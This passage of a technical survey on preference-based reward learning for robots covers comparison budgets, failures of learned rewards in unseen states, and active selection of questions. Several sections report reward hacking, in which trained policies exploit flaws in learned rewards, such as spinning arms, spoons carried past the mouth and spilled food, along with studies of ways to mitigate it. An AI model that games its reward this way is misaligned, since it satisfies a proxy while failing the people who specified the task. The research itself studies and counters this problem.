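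The budgets were 500 to 2,000 comparisons for two locomotion tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 for two manipulation tasks, and performance was measured with the alongside test. PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method both did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the noisy teacher or the one that reverses 10% of its answers. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) also made 10% of the answers wrong on two Meta-World tasks, and their method's success rate fell sharply on both.

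If the learner knows the error rate and uses every answer perfectly, about twice as many answers should make up for a 10% error rate, because each answer carries at most 0.53 bits instead of 1. A neural network may instead fit the mistakes. Lee and colleagues tried training the network to be only 95% confident in each answer, and the improvement was marginal.

Declining to answer did much less harm. On the four-legged walker, agents learned more from teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties than from one that always picked the better segment. In most tasks, halving or doubling the number of questions in the early sessions also made little difference, as long as the total stayed the same and the questions continued throughout training.

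Lee and colleagues also plotted the learned and true rewards over time and found that the two agreed reasonably well, apart from their scale. However, the plots only show behaviour from a policy trained on that same learned reward, so they give no evidence about other states. The paper lists robustness to new dynamics or initial states among the properties B-Pref doesn't explore in depth.

### Human answers in small and large sets

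Knox and colleagues tested rewards learned from human answers more strictly. In their task, a delivery van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 50 for reaching its destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep and 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road surface. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. After learning these rules, 50 people gave a total of 1,812 usable answers about pairs of three-move segments.

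The researchers then divided the answers at random into equal sets, varying the number of sets from one (all 1,812 answers) to 100 (about 18 answers each). For each set, they fitted a linear reward, computed the best policy for it and scored that policy by the true reward, which amounts to a retraining test. A random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy 1, and they called anything above 0.9 near-optimal.

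With 181 or more answers, every learned reward produced a near-optimal policy, whether the software assumed that people judge by summed reward or by regret. With about 18 to 91 answers, assuming regret produced a near-optimal policy more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant for sets of 36 and 91 answers but not for sets of 18. A better model of how people judge therefore reduced the number of answers needed.

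The kind of comparison could matter more than the number. The first 1,437 answers included no segments in which the delivery ended before the last move. When the software assumed summed reward, these answers produced a policy that scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random. When it assumed regret, they produced a score of 0.999. The low score comes from the undetectable constant described earlier, because a van that is rewarded for every move has no incentive to finish its delivery. A random set of 181 answers that included some early endings was more useful than the 1,437 without any.

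Knox and colleagues also ran a transfer test on 100 other grids with different layouts but the same true reward function. They found no significant difference between the two assumptions, although the rewards fitted on summed reward failed about twice as often for sets of 91 and 362. This test is a favourable case for generalising to unseen states because the new grids are made of the same roads, coins and sheep, so a reward with correct weights for these features is correct in all of them.

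### The shape of the curve

The theoretical bounds suggest that the error in a reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This is a power law, so each doubling of n reduces the error by the same factor. If an agent's performance also followed a power law, a few small experiments would be enough to predict how many comparisons any target performance requires. Checking this takes results for at least three values of n, preferably spread over a wide range.

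Ni and colleagues tested budgets of 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 scripted answers on two Meta-World tasks. Their method picks pairs of clips with clear movement in different directions and encourages the agent to explore states similar to those people prefer. On the door-locking task, it succeeded almost every time with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Some of the other methods didn't keep improving as the budget grew. Ni and colleagues think badly chosen pairs added noise, but with only five runs per setting, some of the dips may be due to chance.

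In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) varied the number of scripted answers from 100 to 2,000 on fixed recordings of Meta-World tasks and found their method robust to the change. They also compared several methods at 500 and 1,000 answers on eight tasks. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for one policy-learning algorithm trained with an ordinary reward model and with the true reward.

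| Task | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 98.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Sweep | 87.0 | 87.5 | 98.3 |
| Lever Pull | 79.3 | 89.0 | 98.5 |
| Dial Turn | 61.4 | 69.4 | 75.4 |
| Box Close | 29.1 | 27.0 | 93.4 |
| Sweep Into | 28.4 | 26.0 | 78.8 |
| Button Press from above | 10.1 | 8.5 | 88.3 |
| Button Press from above, with wall | 0.3 | 0.5 | 56.3 |

Doubling the number of answers raised the average success rate from 49.2% to 50.8%. Drawer Open had almost no room for improvement. On Box Close and the two button tasks, the success rate stayed far below the rate achievable with the true reward, so a shortage of answers is probably not the main problem there. More comparisons of the same kind may not help if the recordings lack certain states or if the network assigns credit wrongly within segments.

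This is technically a retraining test, because the reward is fixed before policy training begins. But it is lenient, because learning from fixed recordings discourages the policy from visiting states they don't cover. Shin found that agents could learn the tasks in older collections even with a random or constant reward, which isn't possible with these recordings.

A plateau also appears in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), where an AI model made the comparisons on four Meta-World tasks. Agents did worst with 5 answers per batch, but 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results. The learned function only supplements a reward the task already provides, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, so we should expect some convergence even if the learned function is mediocre.

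Taranovic and colleagues found much larger gains between 50 and 500 comparisons. With one version of their method, average success on ten Meta-World tasks rose from 50.8% to 78.3%. The extra comparisons made no difference on Button Press, where success stayed at 82%, but success at inserting a peg rose from 23% to 82%. Some of the gain came from seeing more behaviour, since an agent that imitated recorded actions without learning a reward also improved, from 46.2% to 57.3%.

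If the failure rate were proportional to n^(−c) for n comparisons, c would be 0 for Button Press, 0.63 for inserting the peg and 0.95 for closing a window, where failures fell from 9% to 1%. The exponent would vary too much between tasks for a single value to predict the budget for a new one. Two budgets per task also can't establish that the failure rate follows a power law, because some power law passes through any two points.

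The widest range of comparison counts comes from a study outside control. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, in which a learned reward picks the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest true reward grew roughly as √(log n), where n is the number of comparisons. That curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 99.0% for log n, 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for a straight line. If the gain were proportional to √(log n), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%. These fits are evidence against steady growth as √n, but they don't test whether the gap between the reward and some ceiling shrinks as a power of n.

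The control studies support a plateau in performance, with a height and starting point that depend on the task. None of them supports a power law, because they test few budgets, usually spanning less than a factor of 20, and a success rate can't exceed 100%. The reward error could still be shrinking as 1/√n during the plateau. The best policy changes only when the error is large enough to make a worse course of action look better, so a more accurate reward often leads to the same behaviour.

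### Why budgets from different papers can't be compared

Four of these studies include the Meta-World task Sweep Into, in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. The number of comparisons they use differs by a factor of up to 1,000.

| Study | Comparisons | Steps per segment | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | 25,000 or 50,000 | 10 | The agent's own training |
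| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | 10,000 or 20,000 | 25 | The agent's own training |
| Kang and Oh | 500 or 1,000 | 25 | Fixed recordings |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 50 or 500 | 64 | Fixed recordings of four policies |

Longer segments account for part of the difference in the number of comparisons, so it would be wrong to conclude that methods became 1,000 times more efficient in five years. A budget of 25,000 pairs of ten-step segments covers 500,000 steps, while 500 pairs of 64-step segments cover 64,000. The first budget has 50 times as many comparisons but only about 8 times as many steps.

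The recordings explain more of the difference. Taranovic and colleagues used recordings that include the behaviour of a highly competent policy. On Sweep Into, an agent that only imitated the recorded actions succeeded 58% of the time, while their method reached 74% with 500 comparisons. In PEBBLE, the agent had to discover how to sweep the object into the hole before a teacher could prefer a clip that showed this.

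The benchmarks also use different teachers. Lee and colleagues' standard script compares the total true reward in each segment. Kang and Oh's script counts totals that differ by 12.5 or less as a tie. Taranovic and colleagues' script chooses the segment whose actions an expert policy would be more likely to take, which gives more direct information about how to act. When ten people each answered 50 queries on two tasks in place of the script, the success rate on Button Press was 56%, compared with 82% with the script, and the success rate on Door Open was 86%, compared with 65%. No single conversion rate between scripted and human answers would be right for both tasks.

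Some tasks are also much easier than others. *PB²* (2025) includes experiments with only 4 to 20 comparisons, but those tasks involve moving a point around a plane and through a maze. Even for one task and one method, the result depends on when researchers measure it. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE's success rate on the door-lock task was 60% after 500,000 training steps and 82% after a million. All 250 comparisons had been used well before the first measurement, so the later improvement came from more training with the same comparisons.

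Comparing methods within one study is safer, because they usually share a task, a teacher and a training length, but the result still depends on the target success rate. Ni and colleagues report that their method needs at most a quarter as many comparisons as its competitors, based on the number needed for nearly 100% success on the door-lock task. For a target of 80%, the saving could be much smaller, since PEBBLE passed that level with 250 comparisons.

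## Whether the learned reward holds in unseen states

The numbers of comparisons in the previous section were enough to train one agent, but they may not be enough to learn a reward that can train another. Reinforcement learning favours the behaviour with the highest reward, so a new policy is likely to reach any unseen state that the reward model overrates.

This can happen even when the reward model's errors average zero. Suppose 1,000 unseen states are all worth 0, and the model's errors in them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest overestimate will typically be about 3.2. If the best behaviour in the comparisons is worth 2, a policy that can reach all of these states will choose a worthless one. With a million unseen states, the largest overestimate rises to about 4.9.

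New comparisons can correct a mistake in the learned reward while the experimenter is still updating it, because the teacher soon sees the bad behaviour that results. After the experimenter freezes the reward, the mistake remains, and longer training only makes the policy better at exploiting it.

### High accuracy, poor policies

Tien and colleagues ran retraining tests on rewards learned from far more comparisons than most benchmarks allow. For each task, they took an expert policy and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, producing recordings that ranged from excellent to very poor. A scripted teacher then compared every pair of 324 recordings, making 52,326 comparisons. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

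The table shows how often the new policies succeeded, averaged over three runs. The accuracy column gives accuracy on the held-out test for the largest set of comparisons.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
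| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training could also produce low success rates, so Tien and colleagues checked how each policy scored on the learned reward. On Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. On the true reward, the same policies scored −42.7 and −5.6 respectively. The other two tasks showed the same reversal, so the low success rates came from the learned reward rather than from poor policy training.

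The Reacher arm had learned to fold up and spin. In the recordings, joint speed and true reward were slightly correlated, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. At ordinary speeds this bonus was too small to change many answers, but spinning fast made it much larger. The Feeding policy carried the spoon past the mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the patient.

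The larger dataset had 67 times as many comparisons as the smaller one (52,326 versus 780) but only 8 times as many recordings (324 versus 40). More data helped a lot on Feeding and hardly at all on Itch Scratching. On Reacher, the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7, even though the policy touched the target slightly more often.

HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward correctly ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the new policy, scoring them 816 and 191. The new policy still succeeded only 33% of the time, against 86% for the policy trained on the true reward, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the policy training. A low score on the retraining test therefore doesn't show that a reward is wrong unless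 the reward also overrates the bad policy.

### Irrelevant inputs, wrong answers and hidden information

Some of the reward model's inputs, such as the joint speeds in Reacher, had no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractors greatly improved the Reacher policies, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing them didn't help on Feeding, because the misleading quantity there was the spoon's signed distance from the mouth, which does affect the true reward. A learned reward can therefore still use a relevant input wrongly after every irrelevant one has been removed.

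Policies were much worse when the comparisons came from a teacher that followed the Bradley-Terry model than when they came from a flawless one, even though the two teachers disagreed on less than 3% of the Reacher or Feeding comparisons. Adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make the policies even worse. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem, since some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation comparisons led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer comparisons.

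Hidden information caused a similar failure. The scripted teacher in Feeding considered where the food went. When the reward model could also observe the food, the new policy succeeded 97% of the time. (Those runs probably used a larger network than the ones in the table, since Feeding was the only task where a larger network steadily helped.) When the reward model could not observe the food, success fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though the policy could not observe the food. So a reward model may need information that the policy does not need.

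Tien and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences in scale and certain other differences that don't change the best policy. The result depended on which states they used.

| Reward model | Distance on the recorded behaviour | Distance on the new policy's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
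| Flawless answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy answers | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network and the noisy answers appear to give more accurate rewards on the recorded behaviour, but they give less accurate rewards on the states that the new policies visited. Someone choosing between reward models by their accuracy on the recorded data would have chosen wrongly both times.

### A task that more comparisons did not fix

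In the itch-scratching task that Tien and colleagues studied, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, moves a minimum distance from its last point of contact, and presses no harder than a set limit. They gave the reward model every input needed to work this out, including the tool's previous position and force. Policies trained on the learned reward still failed after they removed the distractors, used error-free answers to the comparisons, enlarged the network and added comparisons.

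Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input recording whether the robot had just scratched successfully. They suspect that networks learn simple correlations involving a few variables, and so never learn a rule in which each variable matters only in certain situations. If so, the network needed better inputs rather than more comparisons, which is one reason to learn an embedding before collecting comparisons.

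### How a better agent can leave a worse reward

In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the agent practised between batches of comparisons. Its total practice ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five policies from scratch on each reward.

Training the original agent for longer improved it but made the new policies worse, and the compared segments may explain why. With 8 million steps, the agent became good early, so most of the segments showed high-quality running, whereas with 1 million steps they ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues think mostly high-quality segments give the reward model too little information about the transition from bad running to good, which a new policy has to make because it starts by flailing.

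Task complexity can't be the cause, because HalfCheetah's true reward is nearly linear in the inputs. Tien and colleagues' rewards for a version of the same robot ranked good and bad policies fairly well once they had 7,140 comparisons, and their recordings ranged from expert to random behaviour. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but both results fit the idea that the spread of the data matters. McKinney and colleagues didn't see the effect in a small grid world, so it may not be universal.

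As the previous section described, letting the agent practise more between questions produces a better agent from the same number of comparisons, but it may also fill those comparisons with near-identical good behaviour.

### When averaging several reward models helps

McKinney and colleagues got much better results in the two-room grid world described earlier by averaging the outputs of five reward networks. The single-network and five-network versions each learned from 2,500 comparisons, in 20 runs. With a single network, some new policies did substantially better than the original agent, but almost as many did substantially worse, earning close to nothing. With the average of five, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. The original agent's score hardly changed, so the alongside test would not have shown the benefit.

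Averaging works because it shrinks the errors. In the calculation at the start of this section, the average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1. The largest overestimate among 1,000 unseen states then falls from 3.2 to about 1.4, which is below the best known behaviour's value of 2.

Averaging helps only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. In the two rooms, the outer room's values were close to arbitrary and varied between networks. But if five networks all learn from recordings of the spoon approaching from the front, they will probably all reward moving it towards the back of the head, and so will their average.

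### Asking about the new policy's behaviour

Tien and colleagues repeatedly added comparisons of the newly trained policy's behaviour, but the policies remained poor even though held-out error stayed very low. One might expect these comparisons to help, because if the arm starts spinning, the teacher sees it spin and prefers the arm that reaches the target. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with all the earlier recordings, and refitted the reward.

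A more selective version did better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the method finds the best policy for the corrected reward and collects comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. The comparisons therefore concentrate on states that the current reward leads policies to visit.

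The correction is also biased towards lowering rewards. Suppose the hand-written reward gives trajectory A 10 and trajectory B 6, but the person prefers B. Raising B above 10 would fit that answer as well as lowering A below 6. The method favours lowering A, and it leaves the hand-written reward unchanged where it already agrees with the person's answers. The bias makes sense because the policy is drawn to states whose reward is overestimated, whereas an underestimate usually just leaves a state unvisited. Since some hand-written rewards are too low in places, the bias fades over the rounds.

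On tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method needed substantially fewer comparisons than methods that learned the whole reward from scratch. A simulated Bradley-Terry teacher answered the comparisons. Part of the reduction comes from the work of the person who wrote the original reward, and a count of comparisons doesn't include that work.

The test in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) falls between the alongside and retraining tests. After human feedback stopped, agents kept training on the learned reward for 15 minutes in a bowling game and 50 minutes in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. The reward received no further corrections, but each policy started from what it had already learned, so it was less likely than a new policy to pass through unfamiliar states.

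### Covering more situations

B-Pref left new dynamics and initial states largely unexplored, but some newer studies change the setting. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which a robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still ranked the larger cube's trajectory higher.

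When reward models worked from camera images and each learned a single task from 500 comparisons, accuracy fell from 83% to 17% on picking up the larger cube and from 100% to 5% on pulling it. Guessing would score 50%, so the models had learned the colour. Training one model on four tasks, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, raised these scores to 53% and 59%, because a single rule about colour no longer fitted all the answers.

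Hwang and colleagues also gave the reward model a reason with each answer, such as "the cube is larger". Their method splits a trajectory's embedding into the part that matches the reason and the rest, and trains the matching part to explain the answer. They varied the number of comparisons for two tasks, using numerical inputs instead of images. The table shows accuracy after the colour swap.

| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
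|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up, answers only | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Picking up, with reasons | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Placing, answers only | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Placing, with reasons | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

Hwang and colleagues describe the results without reasons as reaching a ceiling. With only three runs per setting, and a rise from 60% to 69% at the last step for picking up, slow improvement fits the figures just as well. Still, 200 comparisons with reasons beat 2,000 without them on picking up. A reason carries more than one bit, so a comparison with a reason and one without don't represent equal effort. The reasons also came from a script and were always correct. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons was enough to reach 78% on picking up, with 1,000 comparisons per task.

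They also tested transfer to a new task. After 6,000 comparisons on three Meta-World tasks, the ordinary reward model ranked 55% of pairs from a fourth task correctly, while a model trained with reasons ranked up to 66% correctly. When the learned rewards were used to train policies on recordings of the fourth task, the policies succeeded up to twice as often if the reward had learned from reasons. Accuracy on comparisons outside the training data had a correlation of 0.92 with policy success. That correlation is based on few methods, but it suggests that a held-out test can be informative if its comparisons come from a new setting.

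Comparisons can cover far more states when people don't have to judge them. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failures. They generated the comparisons automatically, ranking successful attempts above failed ones, videos of the right task above videos of the wrong one, and videos that play forwards above videos that rewind partway. The rewound videos show progress being undone, which successful recordings rarely contain.

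In six new scenes at three institutions, the correlation between Robometer's rankings and the correct ones was 14% higher on average than for earlier models. In several kinds of robot learning, its rewards led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative. These results are only partly due to the preference comparisons, because Liang and colleagues also trained the model to estimate progress in expert recordings and started from a network already trained on images and text.

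### Sorting recordings to expose false rules

A fixed collection of recordings may contain a few examples that contradict a false rule, and well-chosen comparison questions can make more use of them. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid-world tasks to test this. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. The recorded agent usually walks to the goal and stops, so calm water predicts success well. A reward model that learns to reward calm water will reward standing still anywhere.

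Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, keeps a list of recordings sorted from best to worst. It picks the next recording by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward, and asks a few questions to find its place in the list. That place implies how the recording compares with every other one in the list. With correct answers and no ties, sorting 30 recordings takes at most 119 questions and yields 435 ordered pairs. Strictly speaking, the implied answers contain no new information, but they give the network more examples to fit. But one wrong answer can misplace a recording and corrupt many pairs at once, and the experiments kept noise low.

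The IMPEC experiments allowed up to 300 questions on four tasks and 600 on the two harder ones, then trained new policies on the frozen rewards. In three of the tasks, the test environment also differed from the training one. IMPEC scored higher on average than random questioning on all six tasks, including 17.7 against 8.7 on a task with lava to avoid. With five runs per task, only one of the six differences was significant at the 5% level. In a larger set of runs, 2 of 25 IMPEC policies failed, against 6 of 25 for random questioning, a difference that could also be due to chance (p = 0.08).

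Random questioning still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons and needed 1,500 to become as consistent as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times as much data, but they count only the 150 random pairs in IMPEC's budget. Compared with the full budget of 300 questions, it is five times as much.

More comparisons probably worked here because the recordings included some exceptions to the false rule. Up to a tenth of the recordings had low returns, and a larger random sample was more likely to include enough of these.

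### A limit on what comparisons can gain

If a reward is reliable only near the behaviour in the comparisons, it seems natural to limit how far the policy may move. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives how this limit should depend on the number of comparisons. It measures movement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, K, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy is than the original to produce a given response, averaged over the new policy's responses. For instance, picking the best of 8,192 responses gives a K of about 8.

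In the paper's model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons, no policy within K of the original can gain more true reward, on average, than

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so choosing an uncompared response earns only the average reward. A policy can do no better than choosing the best of the roughly 2pM compared responses that are relevant, and the highest of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln n) on average. The part with K holds however much information the policy uses, because a small change in the original policy's choices can raise its average reward by only a limited amount.

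If every response is relevant (p = 1) and K is large, the limit is 3.8σ for 700 comparisons and 4.8σ for 52,326, so 75 times as many comparisons raise it by only a quarter. If K is 2, the limit is 2σ for both numbers of comparisons. The paper recommends letting K grow like ln(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3.

The proof depends on how many different responses appear in the comparisons. The same argument gives a limit of 3.4σ for Tien and colleagues' 324 recordings, instead of 4.8σ. But comparing 104,652 recordings in separate pairs would show only which recording in each pair was better, not which was best overall. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, the paper compares every pair in a small group of responses. With 52,326 comparisons, that group has 323 members, which almost exactly matches Tien and colleagues' design.

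The formula limits the gain but doesn't rule out a loss. An ideal learner in this model gives every uncompared response the average reward, whereas a neural network can wrongly give one a high reward, which selection would then favour. The paper's experiments also measured each reward model at its best amount of selection, and finding that amount requires the true reward, which a real user doesn't have. The paper leaves human answers, policy training and comparisons chosen as learning proceeds for future work. It also assumes that rewards are independent, which fits robots poorly because nearby states usually have similar rewards.

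Restricting how far a policy moves from its starting point has proved difficult in control tasks. Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on an estimated KL divergence, trying four weights, and the policies got worse because they also exploited errors in the estimate. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examined penalties for departing from a safe policy in grid worlds. The truly best policy can be as far from the safe policy as one that exploits the reward, and in many cases no weight made the best policy score above both.

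*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a rule for stopping policy training that provably avoids over-optimisation. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the learned and true rewards, treated as vectors. The paper suggests that the amount of training data might help to estimate this limit. But if the estimate is too low, training can go as badly as it would without the rule. This could happen because a learned reward can easily look close to the true one on the recorded data, as Tien and colleagues' measurements show.

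### What a number of comparisons can guarantee

With enough comparisons, it is easy to establish how accurate a reward model is on further comparisons of the same kind. Tien and colleagues tested their Reacher reward on 1,770 comparisons and found it was 96.6% accurate. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points. They all came from 60 recordings, so the true uncertainty is larger, but more recordings would reduce it.

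That accuracy guarantees little about a new policy, which may spend most of its time in situations that were rare in the data. Suppose one segment in 1,000 shows a spinning arm. About 0.2% of random pairs then include one, so a reward model that gets all of those pairs wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. A policy trained on it might spin in every episode. A dataset needs about 1,500 random comparisons to have a 95% chance of including at least one spinning segment. If the recordings contain no spinning, collecting more comparisons from them won't help.

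A guarantee for unseen states therefore needs an assumption about the form of the reward as well as a number of comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the comparisons vary all of them, Zhu and colleagues' bound applies wherever those features determine the reward. If every state has a separate reward, one missing comparison can lead to the largest possible error under Drago and colleagues' theorem. A neural network is somewhere between these cases, and researchers usually don't know where until they train new policies on its reward and see how those policies behave.

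## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Random questions seldom cover rare behaviour such as the spinning arm. In active learning, the learner chooses the questions, and it could cover such behaviour much sooner if it can predict which answers would be useful. It usually scores each pair in a large pool of unanswered pairs, and the person then compares the pair with the highest score.

### From random choice to information gain

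Random choice gives every pair in the pool the same chance of being chosen. It takes no computation, and it is the baseline any other rule has to beat. Its weakness is repetition, because after 50 answers about ordinary walking, the next random pair will probably show ordinary walking again.

The simplest alternative uses a single reward model and asks about the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. Entropy measures this unpredictability in bits. If the model gives the first segment a probability p of winning, the entropy is

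H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain. The rule therefore picks pairs with predictions close to 0.5. Unfortunately, a model may predict 0.5 because it has no idea which segment is better, or because it has correctly learned that they are equally good. In the second case the person's answer is a coin flip and the question is wasted.

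Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement avoids some of this waste. The learner trains several networks on the same answers, starting from different random weights, and asks about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. If the networks have all learned that two segments are equal, their predictions will match, so the pair gets a low disagreement score.

Coverage rules ignore the reward model and pick pairs unlike those already compared, for instance pairs with much higher joint speeds. This can expose a mistake that every network in an ensemble shares. But a pair can be unusual in ways irrelevant to the task, and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) describes choosing by diversity alone as wasteful.

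Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. The learner draws M reward functions that fit the answers so far. Write p₁ to p_M for the probabilities they give to the first segment winning, and p̄ for the average of these probabilities. The gain is

H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M

The first term is how unpredictable the answer currently is. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew the right reward. The difference is the part due to not knowing the reward, which is the only part an answer can reduce.

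Suppose the learner has narrowed the reward down to two equally likely candidates. The table compares four possible questions.

| Question | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Entropy of the average | Same predicted winner? | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 bit | No | 0.53 bits |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | Neither has one | 0 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.00 bit | No | 0.0003 bits |
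| D | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.73 bits | Yes | 0.21 bits |

The average prediction for questions A, B and C is 0.5, so an entropy rule scores them equally. For question A, the answer would still have 0.47 bits of entropy if we knew which candidate was correct, so asking it gains 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about which candidate is correct. If the person picks the first segment, candidate 1 becomes nine times as likely as candidate 2. Either answer to question B leaves the candidates as likely as they were before.

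Questions C and D show how disagreement can be a poor measure of a question's value. Zhou and Biyik measure disagreement by the winner each model predicts, so C scores as highly as A although its answer would be almost useless. Question D scores zero because both candidates favour the first segment, but a win for the second segment would be strong evidence against candidate 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures the spread of the probabilities instead, which solves both problems.

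Information gain only helps to find mistakes that the learner already treats as possible. If the feeding robot's learner considered both −d and −|d|, it would compute no gain for any frontal pair, but almost one bit for a pair that compares a spoon at the mouth with one 20 centimetres behind it. If every reward it drew were a version of −d, those rewards would agree about that pair too, and the rule would have no basis for choosing it.

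The pool of candidate trajectories also has to contain the pair worth asking about. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) reports that learning eventually stalled when the questions came from uniformly sampled trajectories, because some samples contained no trajectory close to the best behaviour. Enlarging the pool made learning slightly slower. Using trajectories that were each optimal for some setting of the weights led to near-optimal behaviour with far fewer samples.

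*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* goes further and uses made-up trajectories. Its method randomly draws a value for each reward feature from its feasible range, and a person compares two such sets of values. Many of these sets are physically implausible, but the answers can still help determine the reward weights. The learner can therefore use combinations of features that no recording contains, provided that people can judge them.

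### Asking several questions at once

Choosing one question at a time is slow, because the learner has to update its beliefs and score the pool again after every answer. It also prevents several people from answering in parallel. Most deep-learning systems, including PEBBLE, therefore ask in batches.

Filling a batch of ten with the ten highest-scoring pairs works poorly because those pairs are often nearly identical, in which case one answer makes the other nine redundant. Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible. Biyik and colleagues calculate that even a shortlist of 200 pairs contains about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible batches of ten.

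Their preferred method uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. For a batch of two questions with information gains g₁ and g₂ and a similarity s between 0 and 1, the score is

g₁² g₂² (1 − s²)

Two questions with gains of 0.5 bits each and a similarity of 0.95 together score 0.006. Replacing one with a question that has a gain of only 0.3 bits but a similarity of 0.2 to the other raises the score to 0.022. The algorithm builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that increases the score most.

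Biyik and colleagues compared six ways of filling batches on five simulated tasks, including driving, tossing an object and landing a spacecraft. The rewards were weighted sums of a few known features, and simulated users with 100 different sets of weights gave error-free answers to 60 or 90 questions. The determinantal method recovered the weights best on four tasks, and a simpler method did best on the spacecraft task. The simpler method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist and discards the less informative one. Taking the top ten questions did worst overall.

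Choosing questions in batches took about three seconds of computation per question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for choosing them one at a time. The slower method took longer partly because it constructed new trajectories instead of picking from a pool. Larger batches save time but need more questions, because each question is chosen using fewer of the person's earlier answers. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because early answers are the most informative.

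They also asked ten people 150 questions on each of two tasks. Judging by how the behaviour looked, about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing an object into the person's preferred basket. No group answered randomly chosen questions, so the study doesn't show how many questions the selection saved.

### Information gain with a neural network

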